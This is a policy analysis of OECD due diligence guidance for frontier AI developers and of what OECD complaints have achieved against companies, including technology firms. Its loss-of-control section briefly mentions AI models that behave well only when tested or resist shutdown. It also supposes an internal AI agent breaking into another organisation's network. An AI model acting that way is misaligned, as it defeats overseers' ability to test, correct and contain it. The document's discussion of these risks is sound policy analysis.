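Stakeholder engagement is part of every step. Before a company makes major choices, it should give truthful information to the people who may be affected and let them respond. It might also let some of them take part in or review tests. The OECD accepts that a very large company can't engage stakeholders at every stage for hundreds of systems, and that engagement on a particular product may be practical only when the risk is high. A frontier model would be a good candidate for product-level engagement, but it could affect so many people that the developer would have to choose whom to consult.

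These examples have limited force in a complaint. The OECD does not present them as a complete checklist or expect every company to follow all of them. Under paragraph 25 of the commentary to the Procedures, OECD due diligence guidance is a useful resource for NCPs but is "not intended to serve as the sole basis" for a complaint. A complainant should therefore cite a provision of the Guidelines and use the AI Guidance to explain what that provision means in practice. Informing NCPs' decisions is one of the AI Guidance's stated uses.

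### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and internal models

The AI Guidance covers some very severe risks. Its list of potentially high-risk uses begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, including the possibility that AI could make such weapons easier to develop or acquire. Companies should judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. A disaster that killed thousands of people would rank high on all three measures.

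Yet the words "catastrophic" and "loss of control" never appear. The examples of severity concern matters such as criminal sentencing, sexual blackmail, water shortages near data centres and the wrongful cancellation of welfare payments. None of these serious harms involves mass casualties. If a system poses one risk that is unlikely but very severe and another that is more likely but milder, the OECD expects the developer to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever the developer itself considers most significant at the time.

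A few of the practical examples are relevant to loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Developers should be able to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and should consider whether two systems that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. They should apply state-of-the-art alignment techniques, which aim to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. A developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned size could train a smaller or weaker one. But the examples don't cover a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, or one that resists being switched off.

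The strongest recommendation is that when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, the company should stop both development and deployment until it can manage the risks sufficiently. It covers training as well as sales, which is striking in a text that governments agreed on. Its weakness is the word "imminent", because a developer could accept that its next model might eventually be dangerous and still deny that the danger was close enough to justify stopping.

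Models that a company uses only internally receive one brief mention, which says that developers should consider risks before deployment, such as theft of the model and "misuse from internal use". "Misuse" suggests wrongdoing by a person, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an AI agent that causes harm without anyone telling it to. The commentary on the Guidelines themselves is more helpful. Paragraph 109 defines innovation as developing something new in order to make it available to users or to bring it "into use by the enterprise". Due diligence under Chapter IX can therefore apply to a model that the company never sells.

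### The case for the AI Guidance and its critics

Abelson and Bijelic defend the text in an OECD blog post, *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (2026). They call it the first internationally agreed, government-backed guidance of its kind, with support from all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the European Union. They argue that companies face a growing number of overlapping AI rules and standards, and that a single process could help them meet several at once. They also argue that responsible companies will win the trust of investors and customers and enter foreign markets more easily.

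The cross-references are the most practical part of this offer. For each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks. It covers about 20 frameworks, according to Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. The OECD says its approach fills gaps in those frameworks, particularly on engaging stakeholders and providing remedies. That claim is fair, since several frameworks with detailed provisions on assessing risk have no entry under remedy in the AI Guidance's own tables.

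OECD Watch had pressed for stronger AI Guidance for two years and was disappointed with the result. It mainly objects that the Guidance does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. It also criticises the OECD for failing to address governments as users of AI, especially repressive ones, and for only hinting at the weaknesses of other AI standards. But it values the practical steps and the emphasis on affected people, and recommends using the Guidance in complaints.

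Trade unions reacted similarly. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) reports that TUAC welcomed the text but thought its "risk-agnostic" approach was a missed opportunity. TUAC wanted the text to make specific recommendations on labour rights and to recognise that collective bargaining could help regulate AI.

The OECD calls the text "risk-agnostic", meaning that companies choose which risks matter most in their circumstances. This is meant to keep the text from becoming outdated as AI changes, which is a reasonable concern when a list of dangers could age within a year. But it also makes the text less useful to an NCP with two or three staff, which would need help deciding whether a developer had looked for the right dangers. A list that the OECD updated regularly would avoid much of the problem. The OECD planned to launch an online tool later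 in 2026 with new frameworks and use cases, and OECD Watch intends to press for cases on the leading risks. Neither OECD Watch's published criticism nor Petterson's account of TUAC's criticism mentions catastrophic risk.

### How the text applies to particular safety practices

The table shows how well the Guidelines cover the main parts of a frontier developer's safety conduct. Roman numerals refer to chapters.

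| Practice | Provisions a complainant could cite | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | II.A11, VIII.1, IX.1 | Clear, but with no required tests |
| Security of model weights | IX.1, commentary 114 | Clear, but with no required level of protection |
| Monitoring of internal agents | II.A11 and A12, IX.1, commentary 109 | Arguable |
| Incident reporting | III.3, VIII.7, commentary 113 | Arguable, with no deadline |
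| Treatment of whistleblowers | II.A9 and A10 | Clear |
| Capability thresholds | None | Not covered |
| A general standard for acceptable risk | None | Not covered |

A developer that released a frontier model without testing it for foreseeable misuse would clearly be ignoring the Guidelines. A dispute is more likely to be about whether a developer's tests were good enough. Under the AI Guidance, red teaming should be proportionate to the risk, and companies should try to check that their testing tools work. It sets no minimum testing period and does not require companies to let outsiders run the tests. Companies "may" seek external assurance of what they publish about their conduct. An NCP would probably have to compare the developer's tests with its competitors', so it could miss a problem if the whole industry was testing too little.

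Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Paragraph 114 of the commentary covers unauthorised access to computer systems and the theft of data, and recommends strong encryption and access controls. The AI Guidance specifically mentions securing weights and detecting threats from insiders. These expectations are clear enough, but it is hard to get evidence of whether a company meets them, because outsiders rarely know how well it protects its weights until someone has stolen them.

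It is less certain that the Guidelines ask a developer to monitor the AI agents it uses internally. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with limited supervision, and a developer may run many of them on its own computers. If one broke into another organisation's network, a complainant would have a good argument that the developer had caused the harm through its own activities. It would be harder to complain about poor monitoring before anything went wrong, but a complainant could combine the duty to address potential harm with the definition of innovation, which includes internal use. The AI Guidance recommends monitoring how systems behave throughout their life, but does not specifically address what an agent may do inside the company that built it.

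For incident reporting, the best provision in the Guidelines is paragraph 7 of the consumer chapter. Companies should co-operate fully with public authorities to prevent serious threats to public health and safety from the use of their products. A complainant could argue that co-operation includes telling the authorities about a dangerous incident, while a developer could reply that it means answering when they ask. The AI Guidance supports the complainant, since it recommends sharing incident information with governments. Its definition of an AI incident includes injury to people and disruption of critical infrastructure, so it would cover the hospital attack. But it does not name an authority that should receive the report or set a deadline. (The separate Hiroshima reporting framework is also voluntary.)

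Whistleblowers have the clearest protection. Under paragraph A9, a company should not punish workers who report in good faith to management or the competent authorities that it has broken the law, the Guidelines or its own policies. Including company policies is valuable in AI because a developer may break a published safety promise without breaking any law. Paragraph A10 also protects anyone who investigates a company or raises concerns about harm, which would include independent researchers and journalists. The company should also try to prevent reprisals by its business partners.

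The commentary defines reprisals broadly, including smears, surveillance and lawsuits meant to silence critics. A developer would find it difficult to defend a threat to take back a former employee's shares because they had criticised its safety record. Workers who go straight to the press are less certain to be protected, because paragraph A9 covers only reports to management and public authorities. They would have to rely on the wider wording of A10.

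### What is missing

The Guidelines contain no capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, delay release or stop training. One such threshold might be a model's ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The AI Guidance suggests that companies set thresholds for how much risk they will tolerate, but lets them choose the level.

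The Guidelines also set no general standard for acceptable risk. The consumer chapter's reference to "unreasonable risk" is a start, but it protects consumers rather than the public and does not explain what is reasonable. The OECD describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not perfection. That makes sense for a clothing company with thousands of suppliers, which can correct problems gradually, but it is much less suitable for a risk that could kill many people the first time something goes wrong.

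Governments were more demanding in Chapter VI, on the environment. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, companies should not postpone cost-effective precautions because the science is uncertain. They should also keep emergency plans and have a way to report serious environmental and health damage to the authorities immediately. Similar wording for AI would address one of the most likely defences in a safety dispute, which is that nobody has proved the danger is real.

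The environment chapter also gives NCPs external standards for assessing a company. Under the chapter, companies should keep their greenhouse gas emissions consistent with internationally agreed temperature goals, using the best available science. When a company's contribution to environmental damage is hard to determine, paragraph 69 of the commentary refers to recognised standards, regulations and international agreements. An NCP could try a similar approach with the frameworks listed in the AI Guidance, but governments did not write paragraph 69 for AI, and there is no agreed limit on dangerous capabilities for an NCP to apply.

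Without such a limit, a complainant's best option may be to use the developer's own promises. Chapter III asks companies to communicate information about their conduct, which can include how well they have followed their own policies and the codes they have signed. If a developer released a model above a risk level it had promised not to exceed, an NCP could examine the broken promise without deciding how much risk society should accept. But a developer that promised little would be harder to challenge, and one that expected to exceed its own threshold could raise it before the release.

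## What have complaints achieved since 2000?

Even a complaint that fits the text of the Guidelines well may change nothing. NCPs reject almost half of the complaints they close, and most of those they accept end without an agreement. Few complaints have brought money, better working conditions or the end of a harmful project. Some of these successes are substantial, though, and NCPs achieved them without the power to order companies to do anything.

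### The latest figures

The latest results cover the 56 complaints that NCPs closed in 2025, some of them several years old, rather than the 120 they received that year. The OECD compares these 56 with the complaints closed in 2024.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed | 52 | 56 |
| Closed complaints that NCPs had accepted | 58% | 54% |
| Accepted complaints that went to mediation | 32% | 40% |
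| Mediated complaints that ended in agreement | 57% | 25% |
| Cases without agreement in which the NCP issued a determination | 12% | 30% |
| Average length of a concluded case | 35 months | 29 months |

Of the 56 complaints that NCPs closed in 2025, they had accepted 30 and mediated about 12. The OECD says 25% of the mediated complaints ended in agreement, which would be three, but it counts seven agreements for the year. Its other percentages fit the total of seven, so the remaining four agreements presumably came about without formal mediation, although the OECD does not explain how. The success rate for 2025 is therefore 25% of mediated complaints, 23% of accepted complaints or 12.5% of all closed complaints.

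Whether an NCP accepts a complaint depends heavily on who files it. NCPs accepted 12 of the 14 closed complaints from NGOs, 5 of the 8 from trade unions and only 11 of the 28 from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals have trouble building a viable case and may misunderstand what an NCP can do. Because individuals filed most of the new complaints in 2025, the overall acceptance rate could fall further even if NCPs don't change their standards.

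Companies have become more willing to mediate. In 2023, 64% of the cases that ended without agreement did so because the company refused mediation, and by 2025 that share had fallen to 39%. Over the same period, the share of mediations that succeeded fell from 73% to 25%. Perhaps only companies already inclined to settle used to accept mediation, and more reluctant ones now accept it too. But with only about a dozen mediations in 2025, the drop in the success rate could also be due to chance.

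When the parties don't agree, NCPs nearly always make recommendations. In seven cases in 2025 they also issued a determination, each time against the company. What companies do next is much harder to find out. NCPs planned to follow up 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on recommendations in only six. Two of the six companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases the NCP recorded what each side said and drew no conclusion.

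### How OECD Watch measures success

OECD Watch's yearly reviews cover complaints from communities and NGOs, while the OECD's figures include everyone's. The OECD mainly records how far a complaint got through the procedure, whereas OECD Watch assesses whether the people harmed received a remedy. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy* (2018) defines remedy broadly, to include compensation, apologies, an NCP's determination that a company did wrong, and a company's promise in an agreement to change its policies. OECD Watch can therefore count a case as a partial success even if the company refused to negotiate.

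The best-known study of this kind is more than a decade old. Daniel, Wilde-Ramsing and colleagues (2015), in *Remedy Remains Rare*, reviewed 250 complaints that communities, individuals and NGOs had filed since 2001. They found that 35 of them (14%) had produced any beneficial result:

- 20 led to a statement by the NCP or the company acknowledging wrongdoing;
- 20 led to a better company policy or due diligence procedure;
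- 3 directly improved conditions for the people harmed;
- none led to compensation.

Some complaints fall into more than one group. In 11 of the 20 cases with an acknowledgement, the complainants got nothing else.

OECD Watch, which published the study, campaigns for a stronger system, but it sent every NCP a draft for comment. The 14% is probably somewhat lower than the eventual success rate, because the 250 complaints included some that were still open. The figure also excludes trade union complaints, which TUAC tracks separately.

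The study found signs that results were getting worse. NCPs rejected 43% of complaints over the whole period but 52% of those filed since the start of 2012, after governments had revised the Guidelines. The share of complaints that produced any benefit fell from almost 17% before 2012 to 10% afterwards. Newer complaints had less time to produce a benefit, so the rise in rejections is the stronger evidence of decline. NCPs most often rejected complaints because they thought the complainants had too little evidence.

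Later reviews show that NGOs now find it easier to get a complaint accepted, though progress was slow. Thirteen of the 18 complaints concluded in 2017 brought no remedy, according to OECD Watch's *Out of 18 OECD Guidelines complaints filed in 2017* (2018). OECD Watch's *2021 State of Remedy* (2022) reports that only two of 22 complaints ended in full agreement in 2021 and that NCPs rejected half. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2023* reports that NCPs accepted a "notable majority". By 2024 they were accepting an overwhelming majority, which is consistent with the OECD's figure of 86% for NGO complaints in 2025.

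Agreements have not become common, however. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* counts three that NCPs facilitated that year and one that the parties reached outside the process.

### Why some NCPs get better results

Both the complaints and the good results are concentrated in a few countries. Five NCPs received 52% of the complaints filed in 2025, while more than half of all NCPs received two or fewer complaints over three years. Only seven NCPs issued a determination in any case that closed during those three years. In OECD Watch's view, most NCPs still give neither companies nor civil society a real incentive to take part.

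The standard of proof explains some of the difference. In 2012, Mexican landowners complained to Mexico's NCP about Excellon Resources' mine. They submitted university tests showing five times more arsenic in the mine's wastewater than is acceptable in drinking water. The NCP rejected the whole complaint, partly because the tests were "not official". A Canadian government office that received a complaint about the same mine found the concerns substantiated. Daniel and colleagues use the case to show how an NCP can demand proof at a stage when the rules require only credible information.

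The Dutch NCP has one of the best records. *NCP 2012-2018* (van 't Foort, Argyrou and colleagues, 2019) evaluated it for the Dutch foreign ministry. Researchers from a business school and an economics consultancy compared its cases with those of the British, German, Danish and Norwegian NCPs, studied four cases closely and interviewed more than 30 people. The Dutch NCP received 12 complaints from 2012 to 2018 and took ten forward. Five ended in agreement, three ended without one, and two were still open. The share of agreements was higher than at other NCPs.

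Since 2007 the Dutch NCP has had independent members and its own budget, which probably make it easier for complainants to trust the office and for it to pay for good mediation. But the evaluation covers only a handful of cases and can't show that these features caused the better results. The Dutch NCP may have received stronger complaints or dealt with more co-operative companies.

### Heineken and the dismissed brewery workers

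One of those five Dutch agreements brought financial compensation, which none of the 250 complaints in *Remedy Remains Rare* had done. In December 2015 three former employees of Bralima, Heineken's subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, complained to the Dutch NCP on behalf of about 168 workers. Bralima had dismissed the workers from its brewery in Bukavu between 1999 and 2003, during a civil war. The NCP's *Final Statement Former employees of Bralima vs. Bralima and Heineken* (2017) sets out their claim that Bralima had obtained permission for mass dismissals from a rebel movement instead of the proper authorities, and had paid less than Congolese law required. They wanted €200 million.

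Heineken and Bralima replied that the war had threatened the brewery's survival and that every worker had received at least the legal minimum. They also said they had found no sign of co-operation with the rebels.

At first Heineken suggested that the workers meet Bralima's managers without the NCP. They met in April 2016, and both sides reported that they had learned nothing new. The NCP accepted the complaint in June, after warning that it could not decide on compensation itself. It appointed a mediator who knew the region and travelled to Bukavu to meet Bralima officials and more than 60 former employees. In January 2017 the two sides talked for several days at the Dutch embassy in Uganda. Heineken then hired an expert in Congolese labour law, whom the workers' representatives approved, to help review the surviving evidence. The NCP announced a settlement in August 2017, 20 months after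 the complaint.

The terms are confidential, which the NCP publicly regretted because other NCPs could not learn from them. A Dutch action plan on human rights, quoted by Global NAPs, confirms that Heineken agreed to compensate the 168 workers. OECD Watch cites a Dutch newspaper's figure of €1.1 million, or about €6,500 per worker, but a later OECD Watch article, included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Analysis of success factors for remedy* (2017), puts the total at roughly US$2 million. Either sum is less than 1% of what the workers had demanded. Even so, one of their three representatives said they were "very happy with the outcome", according to SOMO's *Historic agreement between Heineken and former Congolese workers*.

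Heineken also said it would write a policy for operating in conflict-affected countries. The NCP recommended an evaluation in the summer of 2018, but the OECD's record of the case, *Former employees of Bralima & Heineken and Bralima*, dates the follow-up statement to April 2021.

The settlement did little for other Bralima workers. Four more former employees complained in 2019, but the Dutch NCP rejected their complaint, saying that the Guidelines do not cover individual labour disputes. The OECD records no wider issue in their case. Another 22 complained in April 2026, after Heineken sold the Bukavu brewery for one euro. According to OECD Watch, their claims include illegal dismissals and corruption connected with the sale.

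### SOCO and Virunga National Park

The British company SOCO International was exploring for oil in Virunga, a Congolese national park and World Heritage Site with about a quarter of the world's mountain gorillas. The conservation group WWF complained to the UK NCP, which published its initial assessment in February 2014 and hired an external mediator. On 11 June SOCO and WWF announced an agreement.

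SOCO promised not to drill in the park unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that drilling was compatible with its World Heritage status. It said it would finish its seismic survey and then stop operating there in about 30 days. According to OECD Watch, it also promised never to endanger the value of any other World Heritage Site and to carry out human rights due diligence that met international standards. WWF agreed not to pursue its complaint.

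The complaint was a small part of a larger campaign. More than half a million people had joined WWF's call to protect the park, and the British government had opposed the exploration (WWF's *UK government opposes Soco's oil exploration in Virunga*). Several conservation groups had also challenged the legality of the company's contract. Rosen (2014), in *Oil Firm Bows to Pressure, Ends Operations in Africa's Oldest Park*, attributed the company's decision to end operations to global pressure. The campaign gave the company its reason to leave, and the NCP probably helped by giving it a way to negotiate its exit.

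Critics thought the exit was incomplete. Global Witness, which investigates corruption and environmental abuse, objected that the promise did not rule out drilling later and that SOCO's deputy chief executive had already suggested redrawing the park's boundaries. Human Rights Watch's *Congo's Virunga Park Rangers, Activists Still Need Justice* (2014) pointed out that opponents of the exploration had suffered threats and attacks, and that those responsible had still not faced justice.

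Despite these gaps, Daniel and colleagues considered the agreement one of the two outcomes that came closest to remedying continuing harm in the system's first 15 years. The other involved Nidera, a Dutch agricultural company that improved conditions for workers on its corn-seed operations in Argentina after a 2012 complaint.

### Vedanta and the Dongria Kondh

The UK NCP had dealt with a much less co-operative company five years earlier. In December 2008 Survival International, an NGO that supports tribal peoples, complained about a bauxite mine that the British company Vedanta Resources planned in the Indian state of Orissa. Survival International said Vedanta had never consulted the Dongria Kondh, an indigenous people who regard the mountain there as sacred.

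Vedanta denied this and argued that India's Supreme Court had already approved the project. It refused mediation and gave the NCP no evidence except its own sustainability report. According to the final statement in Mines and Communities' *UK government finds Vedanta in major breach of trust* (2009), the NCP went ahead using census records, academic research, the findings of Indian official bodies and an environmental assessment that Vedanta's own subsidiary had commissioned. In September 2009 the NCP concluded that Vedanta had failed to consult the Dongria Kondh adequately and had not respected their rights.

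The British government publicised the result in a news release, *Mining Company Breached Oecd Guidelines* (COI News Distribution Service, 2009). The NCP recommended that Vedanta consult the Dongria Kondh immediately and assess the effects of future projects on human rights. Vedanta rejected the findings. Three months later it told the NCP that its consultations already met the recommendations, while Survival International reported that the company had ignored them and hired local people to intimidate the NGO's staff. OECD Watch lists the case as having no resolution.

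On 12 March 2010 the NCP published a follow-up statement urging Vedanta to act. On the same day India's environment ministry released the findings of its own investigation, which Amnesty International's *India* (2010) describes as documenting violations of human rights and forest law. The British NCP had issued an authoritative judgment but could not block the mine, so the outcome for the Dongria Kondh depended on the Indian ministry, whose final approval the company needed to mine in the forest.

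### China Gold and Canadian trade support

Canada has tried to penalize companies for ignoring an NCP. In January 2014 the Canada Tibet Committee, a Montreal NGO, complained about a copper mine in Tibet's Gyama Valley owned by China Gold International Resources. The company had its headquarters in British Columbia but was the overseas flagship of a Chinese state-owned group. A landslide at the mine had killed 83 workers in their camp the year before, and the NGO alleged that mining had caused it and that the company had ignored warnings.

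China Gold told the Canadian NCP that it would not take part. The NCP accepted part of the complaint anyway and repeatedly offered its good offices. While the offer was open, the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw advocacy support abroad from companies that refused dialogue through the NCP. The NCP wrote to China Gold twice about the new policy and received no answer.

The Canadian NCP's *Final Statement on the Request for Review* (2015) concluded that China Gold had not shown it was following the Guidelines. The company's refusal to take part in the NCP's process would count against it if it applied for enhanced help from Canada's trade commissioners or for finance from the government's export lender, Export Development Canada. To restore its position, it could bring a case to the NCP or show that it had talked to the complainant in good faith.

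The Canada Tibet Committee described this as a withdrawal of trade support, but the statement itself covers only applications that China Gold might make in future. As a subsidiary of a Chinese state company, China Gold may never have needed Canadian help. The penalty would be more serious for an exporter that relied on Canadian finance, but a well-funded AI developer might have as little to lose as China Gold did.

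### What moves companies when an NCP cannot punish them

Publicity is the most visible pressure, but it seems to work best when it threatens something the company needs. SOCO faced opposition from its own government as well as the public. Vedanta also received much bad publicity, but the state of Orissa was a partner in its project and India's Supreme Court had cleared the use of the land, so the company had less reason to give way to a British office.

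Attempts to silence critics can also create publicity. After a complaint about working conditions at an Indian supplier of the clothing company G-Star, the supplier brought a criminal defamation case against the Dutch NGOs involved. Daniel and colleagues report that the legal action unexpectedly raised the dispute's international profile. A former Dutch prime minister mediated, and the parties agreed to appoint an ombudsman for labour complaints, though an NGO with less money might have had to give up first.

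The influence of investors and lenders is harder to trace. The Church of England decided to sell its shares in SOCO, but the order of stories in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Soco has announced that it will end its operations in Virunga* suggests that it did so after the agreement, so the sale itself can't explain why SOCO left the park. Complainants sometimes target financiers directly, and 29 of the 250 complaints that Daniel and colleagues reviewed concerned banks, insurers and other financial institutions. One set of complaints, about the Korean company POSCO's steel project in India, set an important precedent for how the Guidelines apply to finance but did nothing for the people whom the project had forced off their land.

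Few governments use trade support to press companies as openly as Canada did. Only 17% of NCPs told the OECD that they report companies' involvement in complaints to the officials who decide on trade advocacy, export credits and similar benefits. A case is unlikely to affect a company's next application for support if those officials never hear about it.

The possibility of a lawsuit can make NCP mediation more attractive to a company, because it is usually cheaper and more private than a trial. None of the four cases proves that fear of going to court produced a settlement. But Heineken's choice of a labour-law expert suggests that legal rights influenced the talks even though the NCP could not enforce them. SOCO was also facing challenges to its contract when it agreed to leave Virunga.

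A determination can also have a delayed effect. In January 2022 the UK NCP found that Bonsucro, a body that certifies sustainable sugar, had breached the Guidelines when it readmitted a Thai sugar company accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. The parties had failed to agree in the original talks, but they resumed talks in January 2025, after the NCP contacted them for its follow-up, and later reached an agreement. The people affected had waited about six years since the complaint of March 2019.

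### How much credit the complaints deserve

Successful mediations are a poor guide to what an average complaint can achieve. The weakest complaints and the most hostile companies drop out before mediation begins. Of the 56 complaints closed in 2025, only about a fifth reached mediation. A company that agrees to talk may also have been planning to change already. Heineken had been improving its code of conduct for years before the Bukavu workers complained, and might have written its policy on conflict zones without the complaint.

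The compensation is better evidence that an NCP can make a difference. The workers had sought redress for many years, and their direct meeting with Bralima's management had achieved nothing. The same people settled the same claim after the NCP brought in a mediator, an embassy and an expert both sides accepted. The mediator thought the NCP's presence and the diplomatic setting had given both sides the confidence to talk. This is a participant's opinion, but the sequence of events supports it. In the SOCO case, the complaint and the campaign ran at the same time, so their effects are much harder to separate.

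In the system's favor, the Bukavu workers received money without having to win in court. The OECD also argues that complaints that end without an agreement can still produce recommendations, determinations and follow-up, all of which became more common in 2025. Even a modest chance of a settlement may be worthwhile for people whose own courts cannot reach a foreign company.

Daniel and colleagues reply that a process is ineffective if it brings no visible change for the people who were harmed. They also show that pursuing a complaint can be expensive. When Thai and Filipino factory workers filed a complaint against the clothing company Triumph, the Swiss NCP would neither hold meetings in their countries nor help them travel to Switzerland. Daniel and colleagues warn that an NCP without the money to help complainants abroad may do more harm than good by creating an illusion of accountability.

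A company may not fully carry out an agreement it has signed. Norway's NCP paid for a consultant to guide mediation over a fish-processing plant in Western Sahara and to offset the imbalance of power between the parties, but the company, Sjøvik, appears not to have done everything it agreed to. The critics are right that such results are too unreliable to replace enforceable rules. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) accepts that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed business practices, but repeats the network's call for binding rules.

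## What happened to complaints against technology companies?

Complaints against technology companies are the nearest precedents for one about a frontier AI model, because an online service can contribute to harm in a country where its owner has no office, and outsiders often can't see how its software works. The complaints about Heineken, SOCO and Vedanta concerned a brewery, an oil survey and a planned mine, all in places an investigator could visit. NCPs have found against several technology companies, but often only after years, and the complaint that most resembles a dispute over AI safeguards has no public outcome.

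| Company | Subject of the complaint | Filed | Lead NCP | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma International | Spyware allegedly used against activists in Bahrain | February 2013 | UK | Findings against the company | 22 months |
| UBS | Financial ties to a maker of surveillance technology | June 2020 | Switzerland | No resolution | 18 months |
| Uber | Treatment of drivers, including by algorithms | April 2021 | Netherlands | Findings against the company | Just over 4 years |
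| Telenor | Sale of a phone network in Myanmar | July 2021 | Norway | Partial agreement, then findings against the company | Over 4 years |
| Facebook | Role in violence against the Rohingya | December 2021 | US, after a transfer from Ireland | None public | Almost 5 years so far |
| Airbnb | Listings in Israeli settlements | June 2025 | Ireland | Not accepted | 13 months |
| Temu | A product bought on the platform | August 2025 | Ireland | Private settlement | 3 months |

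### Facebook and the Rohingya

In 2017 Myanmar's military forced about 750,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, to flee to Bangladesh. The military and others had used Facebook to incite violence against them. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the company had played a "significant" role in spreading the hate speech that fuelled the violence, and Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent this.

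On 9 December 2021, sixteen Rohingya complained to the Irish NCP about Facebook, with help from the NGO Victim Advocates International. They chose Ireland because, they said, Facebook's Irish subsidiary ran the service everywhere outside the United States and Canada. According to OECD Watch, they argued that Facebook had done too little due diligence in Myanmar, contributed to human rights violations through its actions and omissions, lacked an adequate human rights policy, and never provided a remedy.

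The refugees wanted mediation, and in particular a commitment from Facebook to fund educational facilities in the camp at Cox's Bazar. According to the complaint, Facebook had already rejected a similar request, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy. The refugees saw the money as a remedy Facebook owed them.

Three days before the complainants filed, other Rohingya began a class action against Facebook in California, and a British law firm announced plans to sue in the UK. The complainants hoped mediation could provide remedies that a court might not be able to order. They also thought that children without schooling could not wait for the lawsuits to end.

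On 1 June 2022, nearly six months after receiving the complaint, the Irish NCP transferred it to the US NCP and kept a supporting role. No outcome is public. The OECD's database entry for the case, *An NGO & a social media company*, lists it as in progress, and OECD Watch lists it as filed. Neither mentions an initial assessment by the US NCP, mediation or a final statement.

Such records can be out of date. In an OECD questionnaire for 2025, the Ireland NCP reported that the OECD's database was missing statements from three of its cases. But a finding against Facebook over Myanmar would have attracted much attention, so the US NCP has most likely not published one.

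Lack of evidence is unlikely to explain the delay, because the complainants had a United Nations report on the company's role and an admission from the company. The hospitals in the opening example would probably have neither.

### Airbnb and the criminal complaint

On 10 June 2025 the Irish NCP received another complaint about an American platform, Airbnb. It came from Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers and investigators. They objected to Airbnb's listings in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory and the occupied Syrian Golan, which they said were illegal under international law. They wanted the company to remove the listings, stop them from returning, announce this publicly and compensate people whose land had been confiscated.

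Airbnb replied that it complied with the law and followed the Guidelines. In 2018 it announced that it would remove its listings in the West Bank, but reversed the decision after people sued. Since 2019 its policy has been to donate its profits from bookings there.

The Ireland NCP took almost seven months to decide that it would lead the case, against an OECD limit of two. Its *Statement by the Ireland National Contact Point for the OECD Guidelines* (2026) records that it contacted the US and Israeli NCPs two weeks after receiving the complaint, then held a series of meetings about which office should lead. It told the complainants on 6 January 2026 that it would take the case itself. Airbnb answered the substance of the complaint in March, and on 6 July the NCP closed the case at the initial assessment.

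Staffing may explain part of the delay. The office has the equivalent of three full-time staff, and it told the OECD that it struggled in 2025 to meet the time limits while giving the parties enough time to respond.

The NCP closed the case because of a parallel criminal complaint. GLAN and Sadaka, an Irish-Palestinian alliance, had asked Ireland's economic crime police to investigate Airbnb. The police declined, Sadaka challenged that decision in court, and they settled. The NCP understood that the police would now reconsider. Airbnb argued that the two complaints overlapped significantly and that the NCP's handling of the case might prejudice the criminal matter. The NCP agreed that going ahead could cause "serious prejudice". It said it might consider reopening the case if the criminal complaint was no longer active.

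The NCP's caution is understandable, since what a company admits in mediation could matter in a criminal case. But the police had not opened an investigation, and the NCP did not explain what the prejudice would be or why it closed the complaint when the OECD's rules would have let it suspend it.

People harmed in an AI incident could easily end up in the same position. If they report a developer to the police, an NCP may refuse to act until the police have finished. If they go to the NCP first, they may delay an investigation with far stronger powers to obtain evidence.

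### Gamma and the missing proof of sale

Proof was a much bigger problem in the oldest of these cases. Gamma International, a British-German company, sold FinFisher, which secretly installs malicious software on a person's computer or phone. According to the UK NCP, the campaign group Privacy International raised concerns on 1 February 2013 that Gamma's products had been used against activists in Bahrain. Several other human rights groups joined the complaint.

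The NCP received no direct evidence that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it accepted the complaint in June because there were signs that someone might have used the product against Bahraini activists. Privacy International's *OECD complaint* quotes the NCP as saying that these signs were enough to substantiate the questions about Gamma's due diligence and its response to harm.

The two sides met for mediation, but the NCP ultimately reached its own conclusions. It issued its final statement in December 2014, according to Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)*. Citizen Lab, the research group that had traced FinFisher's spread around the world, summarises the findings in *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation*. Gamma had not followed the due diligence provisions and had no policy on respecting human rights.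 Its lawyer had also "raised obstacles" that hindered a complete assessment, which the NCP considered a lack of good faith.

More direct evidence emerged in August 2014, too late for the UK NCP's statement, which had already been drafted. Bahrain Watch, one of the other complainants, reported on data leaked from Gamma that appeared to show the company communicating with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. The NCP mentioned the leak in its follow-up statement. It had requested updates for that statement by 11 December 2015, and Privacy International sent one but Gamma did not.

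The case suggests that a complainant can win a finding on due diligence without proving a particular sale. That would help in a dispute over AI, because the best evidence that a gang used a certain model may be in the developer's own logs. The hospitals could complain that the developer had not tested for foreseeable misuse or checked its customers, and an NCP could examine both claims without the logs. The hospitals would find it much harder to show that the developer had contributed to the attack.

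A second complaint from the same campaign shows how much can depend on the NCP. It targeted Trovicor, a German company that sold internet monitoring products. Privacy International's *OECD complaint filed by human rights groups against British surveillance company* noted that the German NCP had still not decided whether to accept this complaint when the UK NCP accepted the one against Gamma. ECCHR's *NGO evaluation of German OECD National Contact Point procedures raises concerns* (2015) later questioned whether the German NCP was partial towards companies. ECCHR, a Berlin-based human rights organisation, was not a neutral observer, since it was one of the groups behind the Gamma complaint.

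### Uber's algorithms and Telenor's customers

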